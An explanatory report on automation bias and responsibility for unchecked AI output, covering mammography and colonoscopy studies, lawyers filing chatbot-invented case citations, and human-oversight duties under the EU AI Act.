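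### Radiologists shown wrong ratings

A good average result doesn't show how a radiologist responds when the AI misreads an image. Researchers worry about automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each image had a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table combines the published averages for those 40 images.

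| Experience | Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong. Someone who copied every AI rating would have scored 70%, better than the two less experienced groups and about the same as the most experienced one. Like the recruiters who overruled good advice, the radiologists lost points by disagreeing with correct ratings as well as by accepting wrong ones.

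The experiment has no figures for the same radiologists working without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap the wrong ratings caused. A wrong rating on this scale also isn't necessarily a missed cancer. The ten correct ratings at the start were misleading, since a system that is wrong 30% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time.

A newer experiment from Nottingham does include unaided readings, and it used a real commercial AI system. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from the English screening service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The results came out in July 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the main figures. On the 14 cases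 where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In these cases, their eyes also rested on slightly fewer points per second and stayed on each for slightly less time.

The AI's false alarms did not reduce readers' accuracy. In the 14 cases where it marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. The marks came with scores, and a low score may have reassured readers about a spot that would otherwise have worried them. But readers may simply have become less willing to recall women in the second round, which would also have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Since everyone read without AI first, the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

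In another recent experiment, in Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. The rate evidently depends a lot on the set-up, but in all three experiments trained specialists sometimes went along with a mistake.

### How the average can improve anyway

These experiments are consistent with the Swedish trial, because AI support can improve results overall if it helps with many cancers and does harm with a few. The table shows a hypothetical group of 1,000 women with cancer. The detection rates for cancers the AI misses come from Nottingham, and the other figures are made up.

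| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cancers that the AI marks | 675 (75%) | 765 (85%) |
| 100 cancers that the AI misses | 71 (71%) | 39 (39%) |
| All 1,000 | 746 | 804 |

A reader using AI finds 58 more cancers in total, but 32 fewer of the cancers that the AI misses. A hospital that looked only at the total would be right to install the system, but a woman whose cancer the reader missed because the AI had not marked it would have been better off without it.

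Both effects could come from where radiologists look. In a 2025 eye-tracking study, radiologists were more accurate with AI support, and they spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast (reported in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*). This saves effort when the AI flags the right areas, but a cancer elsewhere gets less attention than it would have without AI.

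The benefit also depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. If it missed 300 of the 1,000 and readers behaved the same way, they would find 712 with AI and 738 without. On these figures, readers would find fewer cancers with AI than without once it missed more than about 24% of them. In the Nottingham test, the researchers chose cases so that the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%. Their results therefore help show how readers respond to errors, but can't be used to estimate how many cancers screening with AI would miss.

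Dratsch has suggested several safeguards, including showing the AI's confidence and making sure doctors feel accountable for their own decisions (RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023)). But accountability could make doctors defer to the AI more if hospitals apply it unevenly. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University of London, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a doctor who might have to defend overruling an AI may find it less risky to agree with it. To avoid this, a hospital would have to question doctors who wrongly agreed with the AI as seriously as those who wrongly overruled it.

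### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

A radiologist who reads alone must be able to spot what the AI misses. The best-known evidence that routine AI use might weaken this kind of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it afterwards.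 The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

It is harder to say that AI caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex would not fully correct for this, and the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

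Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average even when nothing has changed. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and their number per patient hardly changed.

With AI switched on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. The result would be consistent with doctors having lost skill and the AI making up for part of it, or with the later patients having fewer adenomas.

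In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, Venet Osmani, who works on clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching less actively because they had got used to a system alerting them. A change of habit would matter just as much to a patient examined without AI, but it might be easier to reverse.

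Two other studies found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through more than 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. After it was removed, their rate was not reliably different from their starting rate.

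Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because they measured unaided performance after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), weakens that explanation. It studied a hospital that had AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years, and unaided detection in the other rooms did not decline. Ordinary learning over those years could have hidden a small loss, though. In a reply to letters about their work, Budzyń and colleagues called it "hypothesis-generating", which seems a fair description of the evidence on lost skill so far.

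If the effect is real, it could also distort trials that compare AI with unaided doctors. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors who regularly use AI may do worse without it in the comparison group, which would make the AI look better than it is. The Swedish trial could have had this problem, because the same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read for. A screening programme could check for this by comparing the detection rate in the standard group with its own rate from before the trial.

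### From one Swedish unit to other hospitals

The trial tested version 1.7.0 of one program on mammograms from one make of scanner, read by 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced, at a single unit in Malmö. A hospital that wants to rely on the result has to ask how its own setup differs and which of those differences matter.

The workload in the Swedish trial fell because most mammograms no longer had a second reader, so a country that already uses one reader can't reduce its workload this way. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, combined the Swedish trial with one in which AI replaced one of two readers and a Korean one in which AI assisted a single reader. The combined estimate was 13% more cancers detected, with a range from 17% fewer to 55% more. The reviewers advise against using this figure because the three trials were designed to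 answer different questions.

Results from routine screening elsewhere are encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI in Denmark, and that in Germany it was 5.7 without AI and 6.7 with it. Neither study randomly assigned women to AI, so other differences may have contributed. The results make it more plausible that AI can help in many places, but they don't show that Sweden's scoring rule would work unchanged everywhere. A score of 10 is meant to pick out about a tenth of mammograms. With another scanner or population it might pick out a twentieth, and more mammograms showing cancer would then have only one reader.

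Software updates raise the same problem within a single hospital. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, researchers in Norway ran the trial's version and a newer one, 2.1, on mammograms with known outcomes. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the share given a score of 10 rose from 87.1% with the old version to 93.5% with the new one. Among interval cancers, it stayed at about 45%. The update therefore seems no better at picking out the cancers that radiologists miss.

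A hospital that keeps old mammograms and records of what happened to the women can run this kind of test before it installs an update. The test takes days instead of years, but it covers only the software, and the benefit also depends on how radiologists respond to the new scores and marks.

After installation, some warning signs appear quickly, such as 6% or 15% of mammograms suddenly scoring 10, or the software failing on many more images than before. The recall rate and the number of cancers found per 1,000 women take months to interpret. Interval cancers take at least two years to count, and one hospital has too few of them to detect a modest rise quickly. At the trial's rate, a hospital that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about 31 interval cancers from each year's screening. A 20% rise would add six, but the count often varies by that much through chance, so the hospital would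 need more than six years of screening to have a good chance of detecting the rise. A national programme that screened a million women a year would expect about 1,550, and the same 20% rise would add 310, enough to stand out in a single year's figures.

Mixing in old mammograms with known cancers that the AI had scored low would show whether radiologists still find them. Adding second readings for randomly chosen low-scoring mammograms would not help as much, because so few of them contain a cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off. That would show whether doctors could still cope if the system failed.

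A radiologist who reads a low-scoring mammogram alone is responsible for reading it carefully. The screening programme decided that nobody else would read it, so the programme must check whether the evidence still applies. The radiologist can't do this herself because she can't track interval cancers across a whole country. The programme also needs the manufacturer to tell it when the software changes.

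## Court filings with invented citations: who answers for an unchecked result

Courts in dozens of countries have received filings that cite cases no court ever decided, usually because a chatbot invented them and nobody looked them up. A lawyer can usually find out within minutes whether a case exists, whereas a radiologist cannot find out for herself how many cancers her screening programme misses. Because the lawyers could have checked and didn't, it is easier to say who was responsible than it was in Idaho.

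### How a model invents a case

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court found that a London barrister had cited a housing case that does not exist, *R (on the application of El Gendi) v Camden LBC [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin)*. Every part of the reference looks right. The year is in brackets, EWHC stands for the High Court, 2435 is the judgment's number, and London boroughs such as Camden are often defendants in housing cases. The number belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates.

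The court never established where the reference came from, and the barrister denied using AI, but chatbots produce references of this kind. A language model learns to predict text from data containing many citations in the same format, so it learns the format well. But a particular case name and number may appear together in only a few documents. A model that has not retained that pairing can still produce a likely surname and borough, and a number in the right range. The High Court numbers thousands of judgments a year, so an invented number will often match a real one, and a lawyer has to check the name and subject as well as the number.

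The researcher Damien Charlotin points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a cited case is real is to look it up. In England, the National Archives publishes judgments free online. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the American non-profit Free Law Project that compare citations with real court records. If looking up a case takes two minutes and the lawyer's time is worth £150 an hour, the check costs £5. If citing an invented case would cost the lawyer £2,000 on average, checking is worthwhile when the chance that the case is invented is above 1 in 400.

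Looking up a case's name does not catch every error. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were invented cases, 20% were false quotations and 26% were wrong descriptions of real cases. A lawyer who looked up each case and searched it for the quoted words would catch about 73% of the errors, but she would have to read the cases to catch the wrong descriptions.

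Asking a chatbot to be careful is no substitute for checking its citations. A British tax tribunal had suggested telling AI tools not to answer when unsure, but the High Court judges did not think this would materially reduce the risk. Research tools that search a legal database before answering also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading products.

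### From Mata v. Avianca to 2,334 decisions

The first widely publicised case was Mata v. Avianca, a New York personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge could not find the decisions, the claimant's lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

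Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Castel punished them for failing as gatekeepers and for standing by the cases after others had questioned them, as well as for the original mistake.

The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, he called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

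Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use remained unconfirmed. He leaves out accusations that no court has accepted and false citations unrelated to AI. The true number of filings containing AI-invented material is certainly higher. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives three reasons: many errors go unnoticed, judges don't always mention the ones they notice, and most decisions of American state trial courts never reach the databases that Charlotin can search.

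The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list that includes suspected cases. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that it reached 100 in October 2026. Neither list shows how often lawyers who use AI file invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

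### What lawyers filed and how courts responded

The invented Camden case appeared in a claim by Frederick Ayinde, who wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed his homelessness case. His barrister, Sarah Forey, was still in training. She cited five cases that did not exist and wrote that the law requires councils to provide such housing, although the statute says only that they "may". When the council's solicitor said he could not find the cases, the law centre representing Ayinde dismissed the citations as "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them, in a reply that Forey had drafted.

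Forey told the first judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, that she had copied the Camden case from her own list of authorities. He rejected this explanation because a list compiled from real cases could not have included one that does not exist. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. She later said she might have used AI summaries in her internet search results without realising what they were. By then she had deleted the list, on a senior colleague's advice.

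Two High Court judges then considered whether the lawyer was in contempt of court. They thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it, and that either would be contempt. They decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because questions about the people who had trained and supervised her remained unanswered. They referred her to her regulator and warned other lawyers not to treat this leniency as a precedent.

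The same judgment covers an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. The client, Hamad Al-Haroun, used public AI tools for legal research, which his solicitor submitted to the court without checking. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge who would read the filing. Looking up all 45 would have taken an hour and a half at two minutes each. The solicitor admitted he was wrong to rely on his client's research. The judges accepted that he had not known the cases were fake, so he was not in contempt, but they referred him to his regulator too.

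By 2026 judges had less patience with lawyers who said they had trusted the tool. In May, Judge Jerry Edwards Jr of the federal court in Louisiana found seven false or misrepresented quotations in a motion that a lawyer had written with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. According to The Straits Times, the lawyer said that a law clerk had caught invented quotations in the first draft. He had asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," Edwards wrote. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion, so the client did not lose everything over the lawyer's mistake. A month later, Masnick's *ai hallucinations* covered a Nevada case in which lawyers who had cited fake cases filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

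Judges have made the same mistake. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* mentions two whom Senator Chuck Grassley criticised for publishing faulty rulings. In letters to Grassley in October 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order, and Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey said an intern had used ChatGPT. Both rulings carried the judges' names, but the judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review, and they withdrew them.

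### Why the duty stays with the signer

A lawyer may let a trainee, a client or a chatbot draft a filing, but she remains answerable for it. The High Court of Justice said in its ruling that the duty to check covers lawyers who use AI themselves or rely on someone else's AI research, and compared this to a lawyer's existing responsibility for a trainee's work. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments are based on existing law or a reasonable argument for changing it. Judge Castel applied this rule in Mata when he wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

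A chatbot cannot take responsibility for the care that the task requires, so the lawyer remains responsible. The rule is easy to justify because she chose the tool, saves time by using it, and is trained and paid to check its work. If she doesn't check, others have to. In Ayinde's case, the council's solicitor searched for the five missing cases and then instructed a barrister to help, which must have taken far longer than it would have taken Forey to look them up.

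The rule doesn't excuse the companies that sell AI tools. A company that advertises a legal research product as reliable may owe its customers something when the product invents a case. But the court and the opposing side didn't choose the product, so they should not have to wait for the lawyer and the company to settle that.

The English courts also distinguish between carelessness and dishonesty. A careless lawyer may have to pay the other side's costs and answer to her regulator. Contempt carries up to two years in prison, but to find a lawyer in contempt, the court must be sure that she knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true.

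### Whether sanctions have worked

Sanctions did not stop the early growth. In the United States, Charlotin recorded 526 cases in 2025 and 574 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Legal Reader. His worldwide count then began to fall:

| 2026 | Cases recorded |
|---|---|
| January to March | 462 |
| April to June | 435 |
| July to September | 376 |
| 1 October to 23 November | 117 |

At the same pace, the last quarter would end with about 200 cases. Part of the fall is due to the time cases take to reach the database. The legal AI company Vaquill noted that the total was 2,184 on 10 October, so Charlotin added 150 cases over the next six weeks. At most 117 of these can date from the final quarter, so at least 33 date from earlier periods. The latest figures will presumably rise too, but probably not by enough to offset the whole decline.

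Charlotin gives most of the credit to better AI models and tools. In academic writing, the newest models almost never invent references, according to a Nature report summarised in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. Sanctions may still have helped, since people in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments rejected more wrong answers when they received payment with feedback. But models improved while courts were becoming stricter, and nobody has compared similar lawyers who faced different penalties.

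The penalties are also small and unpredictable. LawDistrict counted about $1.15 million in fines and other payments, an average of roughly $1,000 across the 1,100 American cases from 2025 and early 2026. Courts responded to similar errors with anything from a warning to suspension. About 60% of the cases involved people without a lawyer.

Better models could weaken the incentive to check. Suppose a new model invents only 1 citation in 1,000. With the figures above, a £5 check saves the lawyer £2 on average, so she has no financial reason to make it. The duty to check would still make sense if each invented case also cost her opponent and the court a combined £4,000, because a check would then save all of them £6 in total on average. But the duty would be harder to enforce, because most lawyers who skipped the check would never get caught.

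### Blame and the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gives the strongest reason for caution about blaming the user. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. The operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

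One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. One of two relatively junior pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. At extreme angles the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

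The pilots made serious errors, as Elish accepts. But Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor and had not yet replaced those on this aircraft, and the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

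Elish doesn't claim this always happens. In the 1980s a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed technicians that no dose had gone through. The blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because investigators had spent months on the cause before the public heard about it. She also writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents cannot show how common the pattern is.

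The Louisiana lawyer was not in a moral crumple zone. He decided whether to file the motion, nothing suggests that he had only minutes to act, and he could have compared the quotations with the published rulings. In Ayinde's case, a paralegal at the law centre came closest to being in one. The "cosmetic errors" email went out in her name, so the first judge had reason to think she had written it. Internal messages later showed that Forey had drafted it and the paralegal's supervisor had told her to send it. She had also repeatedly asked Forey for the missing cases. The High Court judges found that she was not at fault in any way, and referred her supervisor to his regulator instead. They could do this only because Ayinde had given up his right to keep the messages confidential.

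### When it is fair to blame the user

These cases suggest that someone is fully responsible for an unchecked result when they knew, or were in a position to know, that it might be wrong, and had the time, skill and means to check it. The table applies these four conditions to four people or groups, including Harber, a taxpayer who represented herself in a British tribunal in 2023 and relied on nine invented cases.

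| | Knew of the risk | Time | Skill | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana lawyer | Yes, his clerk had found invented quotations | Apparently enough | Yes | Yes |
| Haringey paralegal | Only after the council complained | Enough | Some | Yes, but her supervisor decided what to send |
| Harber | Apparently not | Apparently enough | Little | Free websites that she did not know about |
| Air France pilots | Alarms sounded, but the cause was unclear | About four minutes | Little practice without automation | Confusing instruments |

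Only the Louisiana lawyer clearly meets all four. Harber said that a friend in a solicitor's office had given her the cases, and she could not see why it mattered if AI had produced them. A court must still disregard invented cases, whoever cites them, but a warning and a list of free websites would be fairer to her than a large fine.

A professional who creates the conditions that stop her from checking is still to blame, as when a lawyer takes on more work than she can review. The High Court judges treated Forey's lack of paid research subscriptions as marginal mitigation at best, because she could have searched the National Archives or gone to a law library. But if an employer sets a workload that leaves no time for checking, much of the blame should move to the employer. The judges said that in future cases they would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had taken practical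 steps to prevent the misuse of AI.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware that they may come to trust the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text.

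The EU AI Act obliges providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but it doesn't oblige overseers to check any particular result. Article 26(2) separately requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to choose overseers with the necessary skills. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of duties does not match the causes of the problem. Automation bias occurs where people use the system, and it depends on their motivation and organisation as well as on the design, yet only the provider has a duty to support awareness of it.

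They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system requires knowing the right decision, and in many cases nobody does. They suggest that the technical standards for applying the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI.

Article 14 requires people to check results in one area, remote biometric identification, which includes live face recognition. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work.

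None of these high-risk rules applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act's timetable in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as those in education and asylum. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, it applies from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products, and the delay gives companies time to obtain the standards they need to comply.

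The Act's list includes AI intended to help judges research and apply the law, but not a chatbot that helps a lawyer draft a brief. Lawyers' duty to check therefore comes from the rules of their courts and profession, which already apply.
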